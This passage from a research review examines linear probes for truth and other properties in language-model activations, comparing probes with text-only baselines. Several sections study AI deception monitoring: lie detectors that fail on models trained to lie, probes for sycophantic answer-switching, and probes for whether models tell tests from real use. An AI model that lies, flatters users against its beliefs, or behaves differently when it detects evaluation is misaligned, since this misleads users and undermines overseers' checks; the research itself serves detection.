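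Answering "Chicago" for Obama is an associated error, because the model associates his name with the city. Answering "Portland" for Brenda Johnston, a person the model has no information about, is an unassociated error. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

Cheang and colleagues then trained detectors to separate correct answers from each kind of error. These are the AUROC values for LLaMA-3-8B:

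| What the detector used | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Activation at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Counting page views, which uses no activations, catches unassociated errors almost as well as the best probe, so much of the apparent truth detection here could be detection of obscure subjects. Associated errors are also most common on subjects readers are likely to ask about. They made up 14% of LLaMA's answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of those about the least popular.

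The overlap between correct answers and associated errors also limits how well a model can be trained to decline questions it would get wrong. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors. It then declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. Training on associated errors raised that 28% to only 33%.

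They conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its output is true. This is convincing for a model's own answers. A false answer that rests on a familiar association produces internal states much like those of a correct one, though an AUROC of 0.69 means some difference remains.

The conclusion extends less easily to probes applied to finished statements. "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and "The city of Chicago is in the United States" name the same familiar city, and probes separate them, so the activations must also contain information about whether the ending fits. The strength of the association between city and country could explain this for affirmative statements, but not for a direction that also works on negated ones, where the true statements pair a city with a country it is weakly associated with.

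All the errors in this study were the model's own preferred answers. If a model's best answer is that Obama was born in Chicago, a probe that accurately tracks what the model treats as true should label that answer true. The result is therefore strong evidence against using a probe as a fact-checker, but much weaker evidence against using it to read what the model has learned to treat as true.

### Correct answers and honest intent

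People can deceive with true statements and make false ones sincerely, so a truth probe can fail as a lie detector, although it is sometimes presented as one. For *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false answer and a misleading answer that was not false. For a question about what hippopotamuses eat, the misleading answer is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras.

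Berger trained one set of truth probes on bare statements and another on the same statements given as replies to questions in a dialogue. The table gives the share of answers that each probe flagged as false.

| Model | Training text | False answers | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dialogue | 84% | 74% | 7% |
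| Mistral-7B | Statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | Dialogue | 65% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Dialogue | 80% | 64% | 5% |

The probes trained on bare statements missed about half of the misleading answers. Berger's main point is that, as lie detectors, they fail to catch this kind of deception reliably. But they also flagged the other half, which a probe for truth should not have done, because the misleading answers were not false.

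Training on dialogue made the probes flag more misleading answers and fewer honest ones. Berger suggests that falsehoods are more recognizable as deceptive in a conversation. A simpler explanation fits equally well. Every false statement in the training dialogues was also a wrong answer to the question, so the probes could have learned to detect wrong answers, and the misleading statements are wrong answers too. The models also had no intentions in this experiment, since Berger wrote the answers and the models only processed them.

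Testing whether a model intends to be honest requires some idea of what it would otherwise say. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) first looks for an answer that a model gives consistently across related questions, treats that answer as the model's belief, and measures lying against it. Larger models pass these consistency checks more often. Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that a single inferred degree of belief helps predict how highly capable models respond to new prompts. These results give some empirical meaning to the idea that a model can say something it doesn't believe, at least for capable models.

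### Five kinds of truth and two unusual kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* contains the broadest test of how far truth probes transfer. The researchers assembled true and false statements of five kinds:

- *definitional*, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- *empirical*, such as the boiling point of water at sea level
- *logical*, such as simple inferences from "if" statements
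- *fictional*, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- *ethical*, which pairs a described action with "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong".

They added two new datasets that separate honesty from literal truth, along with existing tests in which a model lies to achieve a goal, for example by concealing insider trading.

The first new dataset covers sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model answered multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then answered them again after reading a message from a supposed expert who preferred one of the options. The researchers counted it as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the expert's. In the comparison cases, the question and expert were the same, but the expert preferred the model's original answer.

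The second, called expectation-inverted, puts the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" before ordinary true and false statements. The user now expects falsehoods, so the researchers counted the true statements as the lies.

In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes scored an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. Probes for any one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four and on most of the tests of goal-directed lying, but they scored only about 0.55 on the sycophantic and expectation-inverted datasets.

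The truth probes scored 0.55 on inverted expectations. A probe for literal truth would have scored close to 0, because it would rank nearly every pair the wrong way round, while a probe for honesty, as the researchers define it, would have scored close to 1. The instruction to pretend must therefore have changed the activations enough that the probes no longer tracked literal truth, though they didn't track honesty either. A probe trained on inverted expectations scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. Reversing its output would give 0.72, so it had learned something related to truth, but in the opposite direction.

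The sycophancy result is ambiguous. The supposed experts included a Stanford physics professor, and deferring to one on a hard physics question isn't obviously lying. The model changed its answer in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it was confident. But the pattern was the same when the researchers kept only questions the model had originally answered correctly.

Part of the gap seems to come from post-training, which turns a model that continues text into a chatbot. Before post-training, probes trained on four of the kinds of truth, leaving out ethics, scored 0.74 on sycophancy in both the 8B and 70B Llama models. After it, they scored 0.59 in the 8B model and 0.62 in the 70B model.

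### How the Mahalanobis cosine explains transfer

Two probes should transfer to each other's data if their directions agree. Plain cosine similarity measures this agreement poorly because it weights every dimension equally, while activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along the rest. The activations in this study had 8,192 dimensions but an effective dimensionality below 100. Two probes can therefore disagree along thousands of nearly constant directions with almost no effect on their scores.

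The researchers therefore weighted the comparison by how much the test data vary along each direction. The result is the Mahalanobis cosine:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) × √(vᵀΣv))

Here u and v are the weights of the two probes. Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each number in the activation vectors varies and how the numbers vary together. If the numbers all varied equally and independently, the formula would reduce to the plain cosine.

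For example, take probes u = (1, 3) and v = (1, −3), and test data in which the first number has variance 100, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated.

- The plain cosine is (1 − 9) / (√10 × √10) = −0.8.
- The Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9) / (√109 × √109) = 0.83.

The probes rank most of the activations in much the same order, even though the plain cosine makes them look nearly opposite. This is because nearly all of the variation is in the first number, where the probes agree.

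Across pairs of datasets, a straight-line fit on the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the plain cosine. The plain cosine was close to zero for most pairs, even for some that transferred well, such as definitional and empirical truth (AUROC 0.99).

uᵀΣv is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the Mahalanobis cosine is the ordinary correlation between those scores. If one probe separates the test data well, another whose scores correlate strongly with it will usually do so too, which makes the near-perfect fit less surprising. The calculation requires a probe trained on the target data, so it can't be used to predict performance on a kind of lie for which nobody has labelled examples.

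Truth directions for different tasks can be perpendicular, as measured by plain cosine, and still transfer very well between tasks. This removes one argument for separate truth directions. Other researchers had found nearly perpendicular directions for different tasks and took this as evidence that the tasks have little in common.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with two labels has to classify every statement as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, think this is a mistake, because a model may have no basis for accepting or rejecting a statement. They wrote statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and labelled them *neither*. They also question the practice of treating human labels as a record of what a model has learned, and question reading only the last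 token's activations.

Their own method trains three probes and combines their results. Each probe separates one category of statement (true, false or neither) from the other two. The method processes every token and learns which ones are informative. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", for instance, the words before "Latvia" don't determine whether the statement is true.

They compared this method with existing probes on 16 models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. An added step let the existing probes output "neither" when the score didn't clearly indicate true or false, but these probes still frequently and confidently labelled the invented statements true or false. The three-way method did better and transferred better between cities, medicines and word definitions.

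Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the direction for "true" was not the exact opposite of the direction for "false", and inferred that models do not encode truth and falsehood symmetrically. Some of this follows from having three classes. If the classes sat at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the directions for any two of them would have a cosine of −0.5, not −1, even though the arrangement was symmetric. The finding does show that "neither" is not just the midpoint of a line from false to true. But the signal for "neither" may be simpler than suspended judgement. Every statement with that label contains made-up names, so a probe could score well by detecting unfamiliar names.

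In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that familiarity matters. They trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then changed the definition of truth by moving one group of "neither" statements into the true class, and retrained the probe on the same activations. The table shows how many predictions changed between "true" and "not true" across the same 16 models.

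| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about invented things | 4.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
| Statements from fiction | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Random vectors | 2.8% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

On word definitions, the retrained probe's truth direction was often nearly perpendicular to the old one. Most of the statements it classified differently there were true statements that it no longer labeled as true.

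Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, since Gotham City appears many times in the models' training data and Norminsk never does. Their distance measurements suggest how this works. Activations for invented statements lay close to those for ordinary true and false ones, while activations for fiction lay far away. A probe can add a distant group to the true class without moving the boundary much elsewhere, but adding a group that is mixed in with the false statements forces the boundary to move. These changes are in the probe, not the model, so they measure how cleanly the activations separate the groups.

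Fiction also shows how much depends on the researcher's definition of truth. Dies and colleagues label statements about fictional worlds neither true nor false. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* labels a statement about Frodo's journey true, and finds that probes for fictional truth transfer well to facts. The results are compatible if fictional statements form their own group, but the true and false ones within it separate along much the same direction as factual statements do.

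### How context moves the direction

Chatbots usually process a statement alongside other text. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how truth directions change when a relevant passage accompanies a statement. They instructed a model once to support each statement and once to refute it, and subtracted the activation for the false reply from the activation for the true one. They did this with and without the passage, then measured the angle between the two resulting vectors.

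In all four models (3 to 12 billion parameters), the vectors were roughly perpendicular in the early layers, and the angle between them shrank considerably in the middle layers. It then stayed level or grew again, and never reached zero. The angle was larger for passages that contradicted what the model had learned than for passages that agreed with it, and in three of the models the angle for the contradicting passages kept growing in the later layers.

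Context also tended to increase the distance between the true and false activations. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the squared distance was on average 1.34 times as large with the passage as without it when the passage agreed with the model's knowledge, and 1.20 times as large when the passage contradicted it. The vectors partly reflect the instruction to support or refute, so they are not pure truth directions. But they show that a direction fitted on bare statements may fit poorly when a document or conversation precedes the statements, especially one that conflicts with the model's training.

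### One general direction or many local ones

Truth probes transfer between subjects, between affirmative and negated statements in capable models, and between five kinds of truth, which would be hard to explain if every topic had its own unrelated direction. But they fail on sycophancy and inverted expectations, so a single direction probably doesn't cover everything that people call truthfulness. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that the same activations contain a general truth direction, topic-specific directions, and directions that work for some kinds of statement but not others.

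To find directions shared by all the datasets, the researchers trained a probe on all of them together, then repeatedly deleted its direction and retrained, as Elazar and colleagues had done with BERT. The first direction alone was between 85% and 100% accurate, depending on the dataset. To find directions specific to one kind of data, they deleted the shared directions and trained probes on one kind at a time. These probes were accurate on their own kind and close to chance on the others.

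The evidence for the local directions is stronger than the evidence for one that covers every kind of lie. The joint probe was tested on examples from the same datasets it was trained on, so its success shows that one direction can fit all the known cases. The researchers raise the possibility that this direction may be a sum of local ones with no role of its own in the model. Their steering experiment also supports the local directions over the general one. On 1,024 factual questions, pushing Llama-3.1-8B along local directions widened the gap between the log-probabilities of the right answer and a wrong one by 0.05 on average, while pushing along the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. These effects are small, and testing only factual questions favours directions fitted on facts over one that also has to cover sycophancy.

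A general honesty direction should also detect kinds of lying absent from a probe's training data, but the results in *Did you lie?* are discouraging. Lie detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie. However, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on 13 models that the researchers had trained to lie.

The general view is therefore strongest for plain statements of fact, where capable models seem to compute something like whether a statement fits what they have learned. A single direction carries much of that information across many subjects. Likelihood and association can't explain this, but common opinion still could wherever the facts are uncontroversial. The local view is strongest for whether a speaker is being honest, because honesty depends on the question, the instructions and the listener as well as the facts.

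## Truth compared with other properties: how much the text alone explains

Researchers have decoded many properties from activations, including truth, a city's location, a user's age and the difficulty of a maths problem. The probe scores for these properties are not comparable, because some properties are much easier to predict from the text alone. On Llama-2 models, a probe for a chatbot user's age reached 98% accuracy, and a truth probe trained on number comparisons reached 97% on Spanish translations. Garg gave the same two tasks to classifiers that saw only the words and used no language model. They reached 98% on age and 49%, or chance, on the translations. The truth score is therefore good evidence that the model contributes something beyond the words, but the age score is hardly any evidence of this.

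### Information and usable information

By the data processing inequality, activations can't contain any information about a property that isn't already in the text. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, because two different sentences almost never produce identical activations, so the sentence could in principle be recovered from them. They therefore questioned whether probing made sense as a scientific project.

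However, this notion of information ignores how hard the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent, which contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans but are useless to anyone who cannot decrypt them. Like the layers of a model, decryption adds no information but can make existing information usable.

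Judging whether a statement is true largely means looking up facts, and a language model's weights store many of the geographic facts needed to judge statements about cities. A probe can provide evidence that the model has retrieved those facts, but only if a simple classifier could not have predicted the label from the words alone.

### Control tasks and conditional probing

A probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model represents. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) checks for this with a control task, which uses random labels that a probe can only memorize. The paper tests probes on ELMo, an early language model, and defines *selectivity* as a probe's accuracy on real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random labels.

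A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's extra 0.1 points are weak evidence about ELMo, because a probe that can memorize so much could have learned the task from the training labels. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

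Pimentel and colleagues objected that there is no real difference between a probe learning a task and the activations encoding it, so researchers should always use the best probe they can find. Their advice is right for measuring total information, but it doesn't help measure how accessible that information is.

Researchers still use control tasks. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROC exceeded the control probes' by 0.28 on average for LLaMA 3.1 8B and by 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

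Random labels can't show whether the real labels are easy to guess from the text, so researchers need a baseline that predicts the labels from the text alone. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, showed that simply comparing a probe's score with the baseline's can mislead. Suppose a layer keeps the part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "love", and discards it for all others. A probe on this layer would score below a baseline that uses each word's usual part of speech, even though the layer contains information the baseline lacks.

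Their solution is to train one probe on the baseline B and another on B together with the activation H:

gain = score(B and H) − score(B)

Conditional probing counts the information an activation adds without subtracting what it has lost. In ELMo, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline came from the second layer losing information about which word it was processing.

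### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A gain of 0.3 could be nearly everything there was to gain or a small part of it. Garg's method therefore adds an upper reference point:

- The *floor* is the best score obtainable from a declared set of simple inputs, O.
- The *ceiling* is the best score obtainable from the full input, I.
- The *headroom* is the ceiling minus the floor.

The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

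U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is 1 if the probe does as well as anything could, 0 if it does only as well as the simple inputs, and negative if it does worse than they do.

For numerical properties the scores are R² values. R² is the share of the variation in the property that the predictions account for. The floor for a property T is then

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

Var(T | O) is the variation that remains in T once O is known, and E averages it over all inputs. Replacing O with I gives the ceiling. Headroom can disappear because the property is already predictable from the simple inputs, which raises the floor, or because it is barely predictable even from the full input, which lowers the ceiling.

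Garg tested the method on small transformers that combined the results of simulated studies. Each study reported an effect and the variance of its estimate, and the true effects also differed between studies by a hidden amount. The probe had to predict the total precision of the studies, which depends on both the reported variances and the hidden amount. The floor used only the reported variances. Having generated the data, Garg could calculate both reference points exactly.

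When Garg switched to noisier studies, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data contained less to find. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the model recovered about the same share of what could be found, with U going from 0.78 to 0.82. The gain from conditional probing also fell by about half, from 0.58 to 0.31. Without the ceiling, either drop would have wrongly suggested that the model's activations had become less informative.

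### Two worked cases

For published language-model probes on names, statements and conversations, Garg uses counts of short letter or word sequences as the simple inputs. Garg trains several kinds of classifier on these counts, using the probe's own training examples, and takes the floor from the one that does best on a separate validation set. Garg sets the ceiling to 1.

Take the truth probe that Marks and Tegmark trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations. The floor is 0.49 and the probe scored 0.97, so

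U = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94

The probe recovers nearly all of the headroom.

The second case is Othello, a board game in which a player places a disc and flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps. Othello-GPT is a small model trained only on lists of moves, and whether its activations encode the board is a well-known test of whether such models build "world models". Here Garg's simple inputs include whether anyone has played on a square, which player did, and how long ago, but they ignore all flips. They give an accuracy of 0.80, where always guessing the most common state would give 0.46. A linear probe that labels each square black, white or empty scored 0.74:

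U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30

So a record of who played where predicts the board better than a linear probe on the activations does. The size of the deficit is somewhat misleading, because the floor came from a non-linear method and the probe was linear. When Garg used linear methods for both, the probe did only slightly worse than the placements (U was −0.07). Adding the activations to the simple inputs changed accuracy by −0.001, so the linear probe still shows nothing beyond the placement of discs.

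The information about flips was still there, since a non-linear probe scored 0.89 and recovered 45% of the headroom. Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier changed the labels from black and white to "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move. A linear probe then scored 0.99 against a floor of 0.81, so U was 0.92. Both sets of labels describe the same board, but "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, and a linear probe can't adjust for that change.

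### What clears the floor

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained probes for place and time on the names of places, people and artworks. Garg's other cases include these probes and the probes for user attributes behind the chatbot dashboard. The scores below are R² for places and dates and accuracy for everything else. Where a row has two probe scores, the first is for a smaller Llama-2 model (7B for places and dates, 13B for truth) and the second is for the 70B model.

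| Property | Text floor | Probe | Share of headroom (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, within number comparisons | 0.97–0.99 | not compared | at most 0.03 of headroom |
| Truth, within other datasets | 0.45–0.65 | not compared | ample headroom |
| Truth, number comparisons to translations | 0.49 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| Truth, cities and negations to negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.98 |
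| Location, world | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| Location, New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Year of death, historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Release date, songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
| Othello board, black or white (linear) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello board, mine or theirs (linear) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| User's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | too little headroom |

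The 7B model has a raw score of 0.79 for both years of death and release dates, but it recovers 46% of the headroom for years of death and 75% for release dates. The percentages differ because spelling alone predicts a historical figure's year of death well and a song's release date poorly.

The probes that beat a text-only classifier trained on the same examples predict properties that the classifier can't learn from the wording. Predicting these properties takes knowledge from the model's training, such as where a town is, or computation, such as working out which discs have flipped in Othello. The other probes have targets with cues in the text. For example, many names of New York City places contain a borough or a number, and in the number comparisons, a classifier can learn that statements containing "larger than ninety" are usually false.

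The New York result also agrees with a test in the original paper. Gurnee and Tegmark left one borough at a time out of the probes' training data and measured roughly how often other places were closer to the target than the target's own prediction was. The average was 0.473 for the 7B model and 0.433 for the 70B model, where chance is 0.5, so the probes had learned little that applied to a new borough.

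For user attributes, the explanation is in the data. Language models wrote the conversations while playing users with a given age, gender, education or status, and were meant to make the conversations reflect those attributes. A classifier that saw only the user's messages did as well as one that saw the whole conversation. The classifier also partly learned the writing style of a particular model. When Garg trained it on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. These conversations therefore can't settle whether the model being studied has an internal estimate of its user, but conversations without such obvious cues might.

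So U describes a property only as it appears in a particular dataset. Truth appears at both extremes of the table. A truth probe tested on the same kind of number comparison it was trained on detects almost nothing beyond the wording, while one that transfers to translations detects a great deal.

The floor can also fall below chance under transfer. A text classifier trained on "larger than" statements scored 0.00 on "smaller than" statements, because every cue it had learned now predicted the wrong answer. The truth probe for the 13B model scored 0.07, and the one for the 70B model scored 0.55. U has no sensible meaning here, and Garg doesn't calculate it. But the comparison suggests that the 13B model's probe failed because it had learned much the same thing as the text classifier.

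### Is the floor too low?

The most serious objection to these results is that letter and word counts are a weak baseline. A classifier that uses them can learn about the world only from the probe's training labels, so nearly any knowledge in the model will count as headroom. The baseline's score also depends on the number of labels. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-based classifier for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000.

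Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tried stronger baselines. A static word vector is a list of numbers that stays the same for a word in every sentence, learned from the other words that occur near it in a large body of text. Averaging the vectors of the words in a place's name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for the locations in Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset, no better than Garg's letter counts. Barenholtz then used vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, so that Paris in France and Paris in Texas had different ones. These gave an R² of 0.79 for both latitude and longitude, compared with 0.89 and 0.90 for Llama-2-7B on the same places.

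If 0.79 is the baseline, the model closes about half of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score of 1. The fraction is (0.89 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79) = 0.48 for latitude and 0.52 for longitude. For years of death, the article vectors reached 0.80 and Llama-2-7B reached 0.82, a difference of only 0.02.

This doesn't refute Garg's result, because the two floors measure different things. The article vectors contain knowledge from Wikipedia, and Barenholtz had already matched each name to the right article, a step Llama has to do itself. Llama clearly adds information beyond the letters in a name, but Barenholtz casts doubt on whether that information is a map. Knowing which words go with a place may be enough to put it in the right country, which is most of the task. Predicting each place's latitude as the average for its true country gives an R² of 0.96. Within countries, the correlation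 between Llama's predicted latitudes and the real ones was only 0.35.

Barenholtz found that the text alone also explains much of the success in decoding inner states. Other researchers had decoded pain from the activations of 25 models, with AUROCs from 0.91 to 1.00 for telling painful situations from matched controls. Counting keywords gives 0.73, and averaging word vectors gives 0.85 to 0.88. Word vectors also identified emotions in stories whose writer had been told never to name them, with an average AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. A story about grief, for example, still contains related words even if it never uses the word "grief".

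Barenholtz did not test truth, which should be harder to predict in this way. A linear probe on averaged word vectors in effect gives each word a score and adds up the scores. It can't detect whether "Chicago" and "Canada" belong together, and in Marks and Tegmark's data each city appears in one true and one false statement. A better baseline would measure how strongly the city and country are associated in a large body of text, and would also handle "not". A U of 0.94 rules out wording as the explanation for the probe's success, but learned associations could still account for it until someone tries this baseline.

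The choice of simple inputs can change the sign of U. For the linear black-and-white probe in Othello, U is 0.33 if the simple inputs are only the square and the move number. It drops to 0.24 with information about the last four moves, and to −0.30 with the full record of placements. Garg recommends choosing the inputs before looking at the probe scores, and reporting results for several sets of inputs when no single choice is obvious.

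### Is the ceiling too high?

A ceiling of 1 is exact for Othello, because the moves determine the board, but it is a guess elsewhere. If the true ceiling is lower and the probe is above the floor, the calculated U is too low. The error is small for simple statements of fact, which have definite answers, but it can be large when the labels are noisy.

Problem difficulty is a good example. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) found a correlation of about 0.88 between probe predictions and the difficulty of competition maths problems for students. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) added text baselines and a second target, the model's own success rate on the same problems. Its probes used activations from before the model began its answer. The table gives rank correlations across five model settings. The last column applies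 Garg's formula to these correlations with a ceiling of 1, which is only a rough guide because the formula was designed for R² and accuracy.

| Target | Probe | Word statistics | Difference | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for students | 0.83–0.87 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.09–0.15 | 0.35–0.54 |
| Model's own success rate | 0.40–0.64 | 0.25–0.47 | 0.15–0.19 | 0.20–0.32 |

Judged by raw scores, activations contain much more about what students find hard than about what the model will get wrong, but they improve on the text alone by more when the target is the model's own success. The share of headroom is again higher for student difficulty, but only because it is calculated as if the success rate could be predicted perfectly. For GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers estimated each success rate from five attempts, so chance keeps the highest achievable score below 1. If that ceiling were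 0.6, the lowest share in the bottom row would rise from 0.20 to 0.43. We would need a better estimate of the ceiling to tell which kind of difficulty the activations capture more fully.

On coding problems, word statistics sometimes predicted success at least as well as a linear probe did. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.81 for the probe.

### When word counts are the wrong baseline

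A text baseline helps only if it includes the shortcut the probe uses. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) studied probes for "evaluation awareness", meaning whether a model distinguishes tests from real use. It compared them with classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens, neither of which would reveal a probe that had only learned what a multiple-choice question looks like.

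*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested whether probes for evaluation awareness detect only the format of a prompt. Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from real user prompts of similar length, then rewrote user prompts in benchmark format. The probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten user prompts as tests, but none of the conversational test prompts. A new probe trained on both formats in both categories labelled only 7.2% of the rewritten user prompts as tests and recognized all of the conversational test prompts.

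Devbunova takes this as evidence that a probe can learn the difference between testing and real use once format no longer distinguishes them. But all her user prompts, including the rewritten ones, came from one collection of chats, and all her test prompts came from other sources. The new probe may have learned to recognize the collection instead. A word-count classifier trained on the same four groups would show how easy the collection is to recognize from the text alone.

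## Evidence strength and how well it can be read

Evidence strength is how well the available research supports a claim. It is harder to study than truth because every label depends on someone's method of judging research. In June 2026, Tayebi Arasteh tested whether probes could read evidence strength from the activations of 22 language models. The probes did better than chance but worse than a classifier that only counted words. The way the claims were labeled explains much of both results.

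### What an evidence grade measures

Medicine has well-developed schemes for rating evidence. One of the most widely used is GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. It has four levels, which the Japanese Society for Dialysis Therapy explains in *Peritoneal Dialysis Guidelines 2019 Part 2* roughly as follows:

- *High*: we are very sure that the true effect is close to the estimate.
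- *Moderate*: we are fairly confident in the estimate, but the true effect could still be very different.
- *Low*: our confidence is limited, and the true effect may be very different.
- *Very low*: we have almost no confidence in the estimate.

According to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, evidence from randomized controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, starts with a rating of "high". Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) list five reasons to lower the rating in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*: flaws in how researchers ran the studies (risk of bias), disagreement between studies, patients or treatments that differ somewhat from those in question, imprecise estimates, and signs that unfavorable results went unpublished. Reviewers can also raise the rating of evidence from non-randomized studies, for example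 if the effect is very large.

The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* explains that a GRADE rating applies to a whole body of evidence about one outcome. The same drug might have high-certainty evidence for relieving pain and low-certainty evidence for prolonging life. A sentence such as "this drug helps patients with arthritis" therefore can't be graded until someone specifies the outcome and gathers the studies.

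The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), which makes recommendations about services such as screening, uses letters instead. Its letters combine the size of the net benefit (benefit minus harm) with certainty, both as judged by the task force. USPSTF's *Grade Definitions* defines certainty as the likelihood that the task force has assessed the net benefit correctly.

| Certainty | Substantial benefit | Moderate benefit | Small benefit | No benefit, or net harm |
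|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A | B | C | D |
| Moderate | B | B | C | D |
| Low | I (insufficient evidence) | I | I | I |

Only the I statement means that the evidence is weak. A service can get a D because excellent trials showed that it does not work, so the letters A to D are not a scale of evidence strength. This distinction matters for the study.

### Truth, probability, confidence and hedging

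In *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his *Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes separated the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence behind it. Probability depends on the balance between favorable and unfavorable evidence, while weight depends on the amount of relevant evidence. A new relevant finding therefore always adds weight, even if it lowers the probability. For example, 5 heads in 10 coin tosses and 500 heads in 1,000 both suggest that the chance of heads is about 50%, but the second result has much more weight. Evidence grades are closer to weight than to probability, though they also take account of quality. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, describes weight as the quantity of relevant evidence. By that definition, a hundred badly run trials would have a lot of weight, but they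 could still get a low grade.

Evidence strength also differs from confidence, which is how sure the speaker is. A doctor can be certain of something nobody has tested. Evidence strength is also different from hedging, which is cautious wording such as "may reduce" instead of "reduces".

Researchers have studied confidence and hedging separately in language models. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) computes a difference-of-means direction between questions that a model answers with a lot of hedging and those it answers with little, and concludes that a single direction controls how much the model hedges. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines the confidence ratings that a model gives its own answers. Those answers were mostly a few tokens long and contained no words such as "maybe", so the steering directions in that study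 can't simply reflect hedging. Neither confidence nor hedging depends on what the medical literature contains, but a probe for evidence strength could easily pick up hedging if authors hedge more when their evidence is weak.

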